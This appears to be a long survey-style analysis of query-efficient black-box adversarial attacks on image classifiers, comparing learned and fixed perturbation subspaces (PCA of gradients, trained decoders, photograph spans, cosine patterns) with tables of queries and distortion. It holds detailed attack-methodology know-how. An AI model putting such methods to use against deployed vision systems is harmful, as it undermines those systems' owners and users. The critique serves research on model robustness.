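Liu and colleagues also measured rank, but they treated each colour channel as a matrix of pixels and computed how much an attack changes its singular values, averaged over 1,000 images. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on bird photographs. When they kept just the largest 20% of each perturbation's singular values, the median L2 distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack rose only from 2.27 to 2.44.

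Dropping singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so they presumably lengthened each truncated perturbation until it worked again. If the loss is roughly linear, a 7% increase in length means the retained part had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the original. A 224×224 matrix of pure noise would have needed an increase of about 37%, because the top fifth of its singular values holds 54% of its squared length. The perturbations therefore do have structure as images, but less than "the top 20%" suggests, because a matrix of this size with 45 non-zero singular values still has about 18,000 free parameters, or 36% of its 50,176 pixels.

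The matrix rank of a perturbation does not indicate whether different perturbations share a subspace. A perturbation that changes a single pixel has rank 1, but the single-pixel perturbations of a channel together span all 50,176 of its dimensions. A fixed noise pattern has full rank, but if it fooled a classifier on every image, the attacker would need only one dimension.

Liu and colleagues also interpret their measurements inconsistently. They suggest that the bird classifier is easier to attack because its changes cluster closer to zero, but they take tighter clustering in adversarially trained models as a sign of resistance.

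### What the spanning theorems cover

The spanning attack draws its directions from the span of about 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues motivated it with two theorems showing that, for simpler classifiers, the shortest adversarial perturbation lies in the span of the training images.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by the labels of the K training images closest to it. To change the label, the attacker has to change which images those are. Let a be a training image that should become one of the K neighbours and b one that should not. The perturbed image x + δ is at least as close to a as to b if

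(b − a)·δ ≤ ½(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²)

The attacker needs this inequality to hold for every such pair. If δ had a component at right angles to all the differences b − a, removing it would shorten δ without changing the left side of any inequality. The shortest δ has no such component, so it is a combination of training images.

The theorem for support vector machines is simpler. A linear support vector machine classifies x by the sign of w·x plus a constant. Training makes w a weighted sum of training images, and the shortest way across the decision boundary is along w.

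Even if these theorems applied to neural networks, they would rule out almost no directions for ImageNet. The dataset has about 1.28 million training images, more than eight times the number of input dimensions, so they may well span the whole input space. The attack uses only 1,000 other images, and neither theorem shows that the shortest perturbation lies in the span of those images.

For two-layer networks trained on data in a linear subspace, the theorem by Melamed and colleagues points the other way. With high probability, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data has length at least

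√(a·ℓ/2m)

where ℓ is the number of dimensions outside the data's subspace and a is the fraction of hidden units active at that image. They also construct a small perturbation outside the subspace that changes the label, provided ℓ is much larger than the number of hidden units. Apart from its sign and length, this perturbation is the same for every image.

This shared direction lies outside the data's subspace and is a signed sum of the hidden units' initial weights, so retraining from a different random start would give a different direction. Gradients for different images can therefore share a subspace even when the images lie outside it and other models' gradients lie in a different one.

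### One model, many images

Tiles directly test whether useful directions for different images share a subspace, because the tile subspace is fixed in advance. Ilyas and colleagues found that ρ stayed relatively high even for large tiles. The break-even value for tiles k pixels wide is only 1/k, or 0.17 for the 6-pixel tiles in their attack. Li and colleagues reported a ρ of 0.5 for a sixteenth of the dimensions, twice the break-even value of 0.25, but they do not specify which of their three subspaces gave this value.

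In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested whether a much smaller subspace could be useful. For each of many ImageNet photographs, they computed the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an early convolutional network. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction an attacker with decision feedback tries to estimate. They scaled the perturbations to length 1, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random unit vectors.

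They then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images they had not used to compute those singular vectors. The random vector had an L2 norm of 2,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 7.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm from the full space. A subspace with less than a thousandth of the full space's dimensions therefore contained directions useful for many images, although the fooling rate does not show how much of the typical gradient lay in that subspace.

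Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give the mathematical connection between a fast decay and the captured share. Scale every gradient to length 1 and compute the covariance matrix of these vectors over the images of interest. Let s be the sum of its n largest eigenvalues, and use the corresponding eigenvectors as the subspace. The average of ρ² over the images is then at least s. The fraction of images with ρ below some level α is at most

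(1 − s)/(1 − α²)

because each such image leaves more than 1 − α² of its gradient's squared length outside the subspace, while the average left outside is at most 1 − s. If s = 0.5, for example, at least a third of the images have ρ of 0.5 or more.

Dohmatob and colleagues computed eigenvalues from 1,000 gradients for each of several small networks, including one that distinguishes the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST. The largest eigenvalue was far above the rest for every network. Distinguishing two digits is a much easier case than ImageNet, because one direction may provide much of the change needed to turn a 0 into an 8, while a classifier with 1,000 classes has many more pairs to separate. Their theorems also concern whether a subspace contains a successful perturbation, not how to find it with few queries.

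Even on ImageNet, the shared part of the gradients seems to have many dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, each of which fools the network on most images. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1. An attacker therefore cannot expect one or two directions to capture most of what the gradients share.

### Random, leading and trailing directions

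Does the spanning attack work because its subspace is small, or because of the directions in it? Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the images with random noise, which gives a random subspace of the same size. They also ranked the directions in the image span by singular value and kept only the leading or trailing 800 of the 1,000. All the attacks used score feedback against a ResNet-50, with the same settings as before:

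| Source of directions | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 97.1% | 590 | 358 |
| Random subspace, 1,000 dimensions | 96.0% | 654 | 358 |
| Span of 1,000 images | 99.1% | 330 | 205 |
| Leading 800 directions of the span | 99.1% | 354 | 205 |
| Trailing 800 directions of the span | 99.1% | 299 | 154 |

The random subspace did slightly worse than no restriction. The difference is clearer when each failure counts as 10,000 queries, which gives means of about 1,030 queries for the random subspace and 860 without restriction. By the break-even rule, a random subspace should neither help nor hurt at first. But an attacker who has probed several hundred directions in a 1,000-dimensional space increasingly measures the same components again, while in the full space nearly every new direction adds information. The saving from the image span must therefore come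 from which directions it contains.

The leading and trailing sets have 600 directions in common, so the drop from 354 to 299 queries comes entirely from replacing the 200 strongest directions with the 200 weakest. If the saving is proportional to ρ²·m/n, we can use the query counts to estimate how much of the gradient each group holds. On average, a direction among the weakest 200 holds about 2.3 times as much of the gradient's squared length as a random direction, and one of the middle 600 holds about 1.9 times as much. For the strongest 200, the ratio is close to 1, so they are hardly better than random directions. These estimates are rough because the number of queries doesn't depend on ρ alone.

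This supports the objection to keeping only the leading principal components of images. The strongest directions in a set of photographs mostly represent overall brightness and broad areas of light and shade. A good classifier plausibly learns to ignore these, because they change with the lighting while the label stays the same. Wang and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the surface on which natural images lie. However, even the trailing directions are combinations of photographs, and they did far better than random directions.

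### Many models

An attacker who prepares a subspace from reference gradients also needs different models to share useful directions, and to some extent they do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations for one network and tested them on others. Across 30 combinations of six ImageNet architectures, the perturbations fooled the second network on 39% to 74% of images, compared with 78% to 94% on the original network. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) constructed universal perturbations from the singular vectors of the Jacobians of a network's hidden layers and found that these also carry over between networks.

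In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count the adversarial directions that two networks share at a single image. They searched for as many orthogonal perturbations as possible, each with an L2 norm of at most 5, that fooled one MNIST network, and tested each on a second network. For two fully connected networks, they found 44 such perturbations per image on average, of which 25 also fooled the second network. For two convolutional networks, they found 15, of which only 2 also fooled the second.

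The method needs only one gradient to produce all these directions, so they are not evidence of a shared 25-dimensional gradient subspace. If a perturbation succeeds exactly when its cosine with the gradient is at least α, then at most 1/α² orthogonal directions can succeed, because the squared cosines of orthogonal directions with one vector add up to at most 1. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this many always exist, rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. With α = 0.15, a single gradient has 44 orthogonal successful directions around it. The count therefore depends on the perturbation limit and contains no information about gradients at other images.

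Yan, Guo and Zhang observed that the gradients of different models at the same image are nearly orthogonal. These reference gradients could still share a subspace, because a subspace of several thousand dimensions has room for many nearly orthogonal vectors. Suppose two gradients each have ρ = 0.5 in the same subspace of 9,408 dimensions but are otherwise unrelated. The typical size of the cosine between them is about 0.003, hardly different from the value for two random vectors in the full space of a 224×224 image. Comparing gradients in pairs therefore cannot determine whether they share a subspace.

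A conclusive test would fit a subspace to the gradients of some models at some images, then measure ρ for another model at other images. Li and colleagues tested only the attack built on their gradient components, and Liu and colleagues also inferred a shared subspace from their attack's success. Against a vision transformer, plain HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distortion of 1.63, compared with 1.24 to 1.43 when it used directions learned from a DenseNet-121, an Inception-v3 or a ResNet-50. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, even reference gradients computed at photographs of faces lowered the median distortion from 1.81 to about 0.76.

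These directions clearly carry over, but Liu and colleagues' decoder is nonlinear, so the directions need not form a subspace. When Liu and colleagues applied PCA to the same reference gradients instead, the attack did about as well as in the full space. This is only weak evidence against a shared linear subspace, because they report keeping 9,024 components from 9,000 gradients. Those gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so the PCA cannot have discarded any of them. Li and colleagues' PCA did beat the full space, but they had averaged each gradient over five models and used far more images. Perhaps the shared part of the gradient is small compared with the part specific to each model and image, and shows up only after a lot of averaging.

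Theoretical results also give reason to expect some sharing, but not to rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, moving an image along the difference between the average images of two classes fools a range of models. With C classes, these differences span at most C − 1 dimensions, and they depend only on the data. But Tramèr and colleagues also construct a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models are accurate and easy to fool.

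The success with faces suggests that much of what models share is not specific to any task. Faces and birds share few features beyond those found in photographs in general, such as edges and smooth regions. If that general structure accounts for most of the benefit, an attacker could get much of that benefit from low-frequency patterns, without a reference model.

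## Do learned directions save more queries than fixed ones?

If the directions that models share come mostly from the smoothness of photographs, an attacker who learns them should save about as many queries as one who uses fixed smooth patterns. Most experiments fit this prediction. Restricting the probes to a well-chosen subspace clearly saves queries, but the evidence that learning the subspace saves more is much weaker, because most comparisons are between attacks that differ in more than their directions.

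### Principal components against random groups

Bhagoji and colleagues ran targeted attacks with principal components of images and with random groups of eight coordinates, using almost the same number of queries. Each gradient estimate probed 100 components or 98 groups on MNIST, and 400 components or 384 groups on CIFAR-10. The many-step attacks took about 8,000 queries per image. The success rates were:

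| Target | PCA, one step | Groups, one step | PCA, many steps | Groups, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 23.2% | 15.9% | 96.2% | 73.8% |
| MNIST, Model B | 29.0% | 17.8% | 93.9% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 21.0% | 19.0% | 81.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-28-10 | 23.0% | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.0% |

PCA did better in every one-step comparison. With many steps, it did much better on MNIST but clearly worse on CIFAR-10, and the gaps are too large to be chance.

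Principal components probably do worse than random groups on CIFAR-10 more because they are never redrawn than because they are learned. The attacker probes the same components at every step and so misses the same part of the gradient each time. Random groups change from step to step, so their errors partly cancel. The estimate from one set of groups has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the gradient. If the gradient stayed constant and the attacker added up the estimates from ten sets, the similarity would be 0.77.

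The attack has to move images further on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Even with the true gradient, the average many-step perturbation was 44% as long as a full single step on MNIST, compared with 21% on CIFAR-10. Estimates whose signs keep changing move the image slowly, which may be why random groups failed on a quarter of the digit images.

Neither result compares learned directions with smooth ones, because random groups ignore pixel positions. An attacker could also draw new random combinations from a larger set of principal components at each step, which Bhagoji and colleagues did not try.

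### Three subspaces in one attack

Li and colleagues ran a much fairer test in their QEBA experiments. They used the same decision-based attack on the same 50 pairs of ImageNet images and changed only the subspace, which always had 9,408 dimensions. The table gives the share of pairs that reached each of two mean squared error (MSE) limits, which correspond to L2 distances of 12.3 and 3.9 on a 224×224 image.

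| MSE limit | Queries | Full space (HopSkipJump) | Bilinear | Cosines | PCA of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces beat the full space in every row, by much more than they differ from one another. After 5,000 queries at the looser limit, the best and worst subspaces are three pairs apart. The largest gap in the table is six pairs, between bilinear patterns and PCA at the stricter limit after 10,000 queries. Even if PCA solved no pair that the bilinear version missed, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and a chance result is more likely here because this is the largest of several gaps. Reliably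 detecting a true difference of six percentage points would take roughly a thousand pairs.

On a face-recognition model, PCA was again slightly behind. After 5,000 queries, it had reached the stricter limit on 90% of the pairs, compared with 96% for each of the two fixed subspaces. By 10,000 queries, all three had reached it on every pair.

Li and colleagues suggest that PCA did not perform best because they had only 280,000 gradients for a space of 150,528 dimensions, which may have been too few to find the best components. This concern is reasonable, because even if gradients varied equally in all directions, PCA on that many samples would find a leading component with about three times the average variance by chance. With 50,000 samples, the actual size of the ImageNet validation set, it would be about 7.5 times. Some of the 9,408 components may therefore reflect sampling noise.

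But a simpler explanation for the tie is that smooth waves may already be close to the principal components of the gradients. The experiment also favoured PCA in one respect, because the learned components came partly from the target's own family. The target was a ResNet-18, and the five reference models included a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet.

Li and colleagues present the comparison as a first attempt. They expect the ranking of the subspaces to depend on the size of the dataset, the smoothness of the model and the goal of the attack.

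### The trained decoder

The largest reported gains from learned directions come from the low-rank attack of Liu and colleagues. With the same reference gradients, PCA only matched the full space, while the attack's autoencoder did much better. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradients have a nonlinear structure that PCA cannot represent.

The design does not support that conclusion, because PCA seems to have kept every direction that the 9,000 gradients span and so selected nothing. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether they treated the colour channels separately. If they did, the 9,024 components they kept could be 3,008 per channel, out of a possible 9,000. PCA would then have selected directions, and its failure would be stronger evidence.

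If PCA selected nothing, the attack drew its probes evenly from the whole span of the reference gradients. Because the attack did only as well as sampling from the full space, the break-even rule implies that this span contained only its proportional share of the target's gradient, about 6% of the squared length. That is surprisingly little, because the span of 1,000 ordinary photographs appeared to contain almost twice its share.

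One possible reason is the even weighting. An orthonormal basis treats a direction that thousands of gradients have in common just like one that comes from the noise in a single gradient. A decoder trained to rebuild gradients produces the common directions far more often. This difference in weighting could matter more than the difference between linear and nonlinear methods. Suppose the attacker draws random directions u from any source and measures the slopes exactly. The average estimate is then

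E[(g·u)u] = Cg, where C = E[uuᵀ]

The matrix C measures how heavily the source weights each direction. Two sources with the same C give the same average estimate, even if one is a neural network and the other draws normally distributed vectors. A nonlinear decoder can still reduce the noise around that average, but PCA with suitable weights would provide the rest of its advantage. Liu and colleagues did not test weighted PCA.

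The autoencoder also has smoothness built in. Its encoder halves the resolution of the image four times, from 224×224 to 14×14, and its decoder enlarges the result with convolutions. Random codes therefore tend to produce patterns in which neighbouring pixels are correlated, whatever the decoder has learned. PCA on 9,000 noisy gradients does not have this built-in smoothness. A comparison with bilinear or cosine patterns would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness alone, but neither the main text nor the appendices include one.

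The paper includes one comparison with a fixed subspace. According to its appendix on settings, the score-based baseline was the version of Bandits that uses tiles as well as carry-over. Compared with that baseline, the learned directions cut median distortion by about three quarters on birds and by more than half on ImageNet. Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that learned directions can beat fixed ones by a wide margin.

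However, Liu and colleagues' Bandits baseline looks too weak. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* reports that Bandits with tiles fooled a ResNet-50 on about three quarters of images within an L2 distance of 5 and 2,000 queries, so its median distortion must have been below 5. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 queries but got a median of 10.55 on ImageNet. Their target may have been harder to attack. They also used Bandits' default settings while searching for the smallest workable perturbation limit, and settings chosen for one limit may work badly at others.

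### A thousand photographs, used in two ways

An attacker with 1,000 labelled photographs can either use the photographs' span as the subspace or train reference models on them. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, using the Subspace Attack of Yan, Guo and Zhang to test the reference models. The Subspace Attack had a success rate of 58.7% against the ResNet-50, 68.6% against a VGG-16 and 59% against a DenseNet-121. Using the photographs' span gave a success rate of at least 97.5% against each network.

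The reference models did worse than no preparation. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the Subspace Attack averages about 4,500 queries on the ResNet-50, 3,500 on the VGG-16 and 4,500 on the DenseNet-121, compared with about 860, 720 and 710 for RGF in the full space. Even allowing for the Subspace Attack's original design for L∞ limits, it is hard to treat learned directions as a single category, because the same photographs helped or hurt depending on how they were used.

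Wang and colleagues did not test smooth patterns, but an indirect comparison is possible. They took their L2 limit and query budget from the P-RGF experiments of Cheng and colleagues, who had added tiles to the same RGF attack. Again counting failures as 10,000 queries, the reductions in mean queries relative to the full space were:

| Directions | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 1.6 times fewer | 2.1 times fewer |
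| Span of 1,000 photographs | 2.1 times fewer | 1.4 times fewer |

Each method saves more queries than the other on one network. The two groups attacked different images with their own implementations, so the individual factors are approximate. They still suggest that the tiles, which need no photographs, save about as many queries as the photographs do.

### Directions recomputed for every image

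Zhou and colleagues' EigenBA attack uses a reference model to find new directions at the current image, so it could beat a fixed basis even if no learned subspace works well for all images. Its closest fixed competitor is SimBA-DCT, which runs the same kind of search along cosine patterns. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, EigenBA needed about half as many queries as SimBA-DCT, with success rates of 98.6% and 98.8% respectively, but its perturbations were larger.

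If the loss is roughly linear, the number of queries in this kind of search is inversely proportional to the square of the perturbation's length. If SimBA-DCT were allowed perturbations as long as EigenBA's, its mean would then fall from 1,056 queries to between 770 and 800, compared with EigenBA's 518. SimBA-DCT would still need about 1.5 times as many queries as EigenBA, instead of 2 times as many.

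For targeted attacks, the same correction removes EigenBA's advantage. At equal length, SimBA-DCT would need roughly 3,800 to 4,400 queries, depending on how many of its failed attacks would succeed with the larger step. EigenBA needed 4,140.

On CIFAR-10, EigenBA clearly won without any correction, but the fixed basis hardly helps there. Searching along cosines took 440 queries, only 7% fewer than the 471 for single pixels, compared with a 30% saving on ImageNet. Each pixel in a 32×32 image covers more of the scene, so neighbouring slopes probably have less in common. Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern with AutoZOOM, whose trained decoder clearly beat bilinear enlargement on CIFAR-10 but saved only 5% of the queries on ImageNet. Learned directions may therefore help most on small images, where attackers have the least need to save queries.

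Using a reference model's representation does not guarantee a better attack. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, a baseline that changes randomly chosen entries of the representation succeeded on 64.2% of images, while SimBA-DCT succeeded on 81.3% with fewer queries.

On large images, EigenBA searches for learned directions inside a fixed tile subspace. To speed up the singular value decomposition, Zhou and colleagues describe averaging the Jacobian over blocks of adjacent pixels, which makes the resulting directions constant within each block. This is a sensible combination, and P-RGF also worked best with tiles and a reference gradient together. Because of the tiling, the comparison with SimBA-DCT is partly between two kinds of smooth pattern.

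### Nonlinear projections and the choice of scale

*Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) extended QEBA from linear subspaces to trained decoders. Its attack, NonLinear-BA, feeds random codes into the decoder of an autoencoder or a similar generative network and uses the outputs as probes at the decision boundary. Li and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of celebrity faces.

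They also derived bounds on the cosine similarity between the estimate and the gradient g. Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder, and let L and l be the largest and smallest factors by which the decoder stretches a small change in the code. For very small probes, the bounds are

c·√(B/n)·‖Jᵀg‖/(L‖g‖) ≤ E[cos(ĝ, g)] ≤ c·√(B/n)·‖Jᵀg‖/(l‖g‖)

An orthonormal basis preserves lengths, so L and l are both 1 and both bounds equal QEBA's formula, c·ρ·√(B/n). With larger probes, a nonlinear decoder's curvature reduces the lower bound, but the decoder can also have a better Jacobian at a particular image. Li, Li and colleagues prove that some nonlinear projections have a strictly higher lower bound than linear ones.

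Mahmood and Rathbun cite this higher bound as the reason NonLinear-BA can outperform HopSkipJump and QEBA. The theorem does not establish this, because a higher guaranteed minimum does not imply a higher actual cosine, and the existence of a good projection does not mean that training will find it. Li, Li and colleagues conclude more cautiously from their experiments that linear and nonlinear projections each have advantages under different conditions.

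The size of the search space may matter as much as whether it is learned. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, 2021) introduced PSBA, which trains a generator at increasing resolutions and attacks at the one that works best. The paper proves that an optimal scale exists and reports that this scale is fairly stable across models and datasets. PSBA substantially outperformed the earlier attacks, but this advantage may not come from the learned generator alone, because PSBA also uses a well-chosen resolution, and an attacker can choose a good resolution for bilinear patterns too.

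QEBA's formula shows why the subspace's dimension, n, matters. Suppose the attacker ranks the directions so that each holds less of the gradient than the one before. Adding directions raises ρ but spreads the same B probes over more dimensions. The squared cosine is proportional to ρ²·B/n, and ρ²/n falls as n grows, so the best choice for a single estimate with exact slopes is n = B, where the attacker measures every direction in the subspace. Over a whole attack, the best n is larger because later steps can probe directions that earlier ones missed.

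This weakens any comparison that uses only one size, including QEBA's. PCA is designed to put as much of the gradient as possible into the first few components, so a learned basis might be better at 500 dimensions but no better at 9,408. A fixed basis could also do better at a different size. Li, Ji and colleagues found that their cosine attack worked best with 1,500 to 4,000 dimensions, depending on the network.

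According to *BlackboxBench*, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, like QEBA, keep HopSkipJump's framework and change how the attacker estimates the gradient. An experimenter could therefore run these samplers in one program, with the same starting images, step sizes and number of probes.

### The experiment that would decide it

The most informative experiment would repeat the low-rank attack of Liu and colleagues with low-frequency cosines in place of the trained decoder. Their attack has the largest reported gains but was tested without this control. The experimenter would choose the number of cosines on a different network, then attack the same images with both versions at budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 queries. Because both versions attack the same images, about a thousand would be enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The targets should include the bird classifier trained from scratch,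 where the decoder cut the median distortion by about two thirds. If cosines reduce it by a similar amount, learning the directions adds little.

If the decoder performs better, two more runs would show why. The first would use the same decoder with random, untrained weights, which keeps the convolutions but removes everything learned from gradients. The second would add up many outputs of the trained decoder, each multiplied by a random coefficient, and use the sums as probes. These sums are close to normally distributed and have the same matrix C as the decoder's outputs. If they work as well as those outputs, the attacker needs the right weighting of directions but not a nonlinear search space.

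## How much data and computation learned directions need

An attacker who learns directions needs data and computation before the first query, and benefits only by making fewer queries later. The table below gives estimates of these requirements for 224×224 colour images. One direction has 150,528 numbers, or 0.6 MB at four bytes each. A backward pass computes one gradient through a reference model. The last column gives the number of multiplications unless otherwise noted.

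| Source of directions | Images | Labels | Reference models | Backward passes | Storage | Work per direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear grid | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | None | 0.6 million |
| Low-frequency cosines | 0 | No | 0 | 0 | None | 11 million |
| Span of photographs | 1,000 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.6 GB | 151 million |
| PCA of gradients (QEBA-I) | 280,000 | No | 5, downloaded | 1.4 million | 169 GB, then 5.7 GB | 1.4 billion |
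| Trained decoder (low-rank attack) | 9,000 | No | 1, downloaded | 9,000, plus attribution and training | 11 GB, then the decoder | One decoder pass |
| Subspace Attack | 75,000 | Yes | 3, trained | About 20 million | 0.2 GB | One backward pass |
| P-RGF | 0 | No | 1, downloaded | 0 | 0.2 GB | One backward pass per 50 directions |

The figure of 20 million for the Subspace Attack assumes 90 rounds of training, a common choice for ImageNet networks, on the 75,000 images. Only training requires labels, because an attacker who computes gradients on a downloaded model can use the model's predicted class instead.

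QEBA-I needs by far the most storage. The 280,000 gradients that Li and colleagues report, each averaged over five models, require 1.4 million backward passes and 169 GB, and the 9,408 components take up another 5.7 GB. However, their stated source, the ImageNet validation set, has only 50,000 images. Even if they counted each model's gradients separately, 280,000 gradients would still require 56,000 images. Computing the averaged gradients for the whole validation set would take 250,000 backward passes and 30 GB.

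The computation takes less time than one might expect from these numbers. On a GPU that sustains ten trillion operations per second, 1.4 million backward passes take roughly an hour, and training the three reference models of the Subspace Attack takes about 11 hours. Orthonormalising 1,000 photographs takes seconds on a laptop. During the attack, each QEBA-I direction takes about a third of the computation that a ResNet-50 uses to classify an image.

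Some attacks need more elaborate preparation. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* describes *DifAttack*, which trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images. The attacker must first make the adversarial image in each pair, which can take many backward passes.

### Principal components of a file too large for memory

The usual route to principal components goes through the covariance matrix, which for 150,528 dimensions would take up 91 GB. Li and colleagues instead used randomised PCA, a method that Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, survey and analyse. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the gradients, after subtracting their mean. To find n components, the attacker takes four steps:

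1. **Sample.** The attacker draws a random matrix Ω with slightly more than n columns and computes Y = XΩ.
2. **Orthonormalise.** The attacker turns the columns of Y into an orthonormal set Q.
3. **Compress.** The attacker computes B = QᵀX, which has as many columns as X but only slightly more than n rows.
4. **Decompose.** A singular value decomposition gives B = UΣVᵀ, and the first n columns of V approximate the leading principal components.

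The method works because each column of Y is a random mixture of the columns of X, and the strongest directions in the data dominate nearly every mixture. Extra columns make it less likely that the random mixtures miss one of these directions. Halko and colleagues found that five or ten extra columns are often enough.

Randomized PCA takes an estimated Km·log n + (K + m)n² operations to find n principal components of K gradients in m dimensions, compared with Kmn for classical methods. Because n is large in QEBA-I, the second term dominates and the saving is only about tenfold, rather than the several hundredfold that the first term alone would give.

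Reading the file matters more. Classical methods go through the data a number of times proportional to n, while the randomised method needs only a few passes. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Pass PCA of Large High-Dimensional Data*, found the first 50 components of a 150 GB file in 24 minutes on a 24-core computer, using less than 1 GB of memory. That is about 100 MB per second, a typical speed for a hard disk, so reading probably took most of the time. At that speed, one pass over QEBA-I's 169 GB would take 27 minutes and two would take less than an hour, but one pass for each of 9,408 components would take about six months.

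The attacker also never needs all of X in memory. Each gradient is one row of X, and Li and colleagues store the rows separately. Multiplying a row by Ω gives the corresponding row of Y, and B is a sum with one term per row, so the attacker can load the rows one at a time. *An algorithm for the principal component analysis of large data sets* (2010) applied randomised PCA to a data set on disk when less than a hundredth of it fitted in memory.

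The single-pass method needs only XΩ and Xᵀ(XΩ). The attacker can update both after computing each gradient and then discard the gradient, so there is no need for a file of gradients. For QEBA-I, this would replace 169 GB on disk with about 22 GB in memory. That is much more than the 1 GB Yu and colleagues needed, because QEBA-I keeps 9,408 components instead of 50.

Randomised PCA is less accurate when the singular values fall slowly, because the many weak directions make up more of each mixture. The usual remedy is to apply the method to (XXᵀ)ᴾX, which has the same singular vectors as X but raises every singular value to the power 2P + 1. With P = 1, a direction twice as strong as another becomes eight times as strong, but the number of passes rises from two to four. Gradients probably need this treatment, since Ilyas and colleagues found that principal components do not make them sparse.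 Too few passes could be another reason why QEBA-I did no better than smooth patterns.

Liu and colleagues cite the time and memory PCA needs as one reason to train an autoencoder instead. This is a fair objection for 280,000 gradients, but their own 9,000 gradients take up 5.4 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

### How many images, and of what

The images for a spanning attack can come from almost any collection of photographs. Wang and colleagues replaced their ImageNet sample with images from only 50 of the 1,000 classes, and then with images from Flickr8k, a separate collection of everyday photographs. The target was again a ResNet-50 that returns scores:

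| Source of images | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| None (full space) | 97.1% | 590 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 99.1% | 330 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 99.1% | 317 |
| Flickr8k | 99.0% | 318 |

The mismatched images did slightly better than the matched ones, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The attack seems to need only the structure that all photographs share. The experiment does not show how a basis built from photographs would work on X-rays or satellite radar images.

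The number of images matters more than their source. Between 100 and 1,000 images, a larger set always worked better, and about 400 were enough to beat full-space sampling. Smaller sets probably fail because their span holds too little of the gradient. The span of 1,000 images appeared to hold about 1.8 times its proportional share of the gradient's squared length. If this factor is the same for smaller sets, ρ is 0.11 with 1,000 images, 0.07 with 400 and 0.03 with 100. For a linear loss, the shortest successful perturbation inside the span would then be about 9, 14 and 29 times as long as the shortest one overall, so with smaller sets, fewer of the attacked images would have one within the permitted distortion. Wang and colleagues expect the benefit to peak at some larger set size and then decline, because the span eventually approaches the full space.

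The low-rank attack also works well with fewer auxiliary images. Liu and colleagues varied the number of these images in attacks on the bird classifier they had trained from scratch. Plain HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distortion of 1.81 on this classifier. With directions learned from 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 ImageNet images, the medians were 0.72, 0.79, 0.72 and 0.58. The first 1,000 images provided almost 90% of the improvement achieved with 9,000. The medians come from 100 attacked images and do not fall steadily, so part of the gain from the last 3,000 may be due to chance.

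They also changed the kind of image, with two methods of computing the attribution maps, LIME and SHAP. These are the median distortions on the same bird classifier:

| Auxiliary images | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Varied collections did better than specialised ones, but even images of faces and cars gave less than half the distortion of the original attack. Liu and colleagues separately tested sets in which between 0% and 30% of the auxiliary images came from ImageNet's bird classes. A higher share of birds helped, but a set with none clearly beat the original attack. These tests changed only the images at which the attacker computes gradients. The reference model was always an ImageNet network, so it had learned to recognise birds even when the auxiliary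 images were faces.

### How good the reference model has to be

The choice of reference model made about as much difference as the choice of images. Against a vision transformer, with auxiliary images from Caltech-101 and LIME, the median distortion was 1.24 with a ResNet-50 as the reference, 1.32 with a DenseNet-121 and 1.43 with an Inception-v3. Without learned directions it was 1.63, so the best reference reduced the distortion by almost twice as much as the worst. Liu and colleagues suggest trying several downloaded models, but each trial against the target takes queries, so an attacker would do better to compare them on another local model first.

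Training a reference model takes much more data than spanning a subspace. Yan and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 references for their Subspace Attack on sets of three sizes. The results below are for untargeted attacks with dropout of up to 50%, and the first row is Bandits, which uses no reference model:

| Labelled training images | Mean queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 713 | 1.2% |
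| 2,000 | 392 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 212 | 0.3% |
| 50,000 (the target's own) | 111 | 0.2% |

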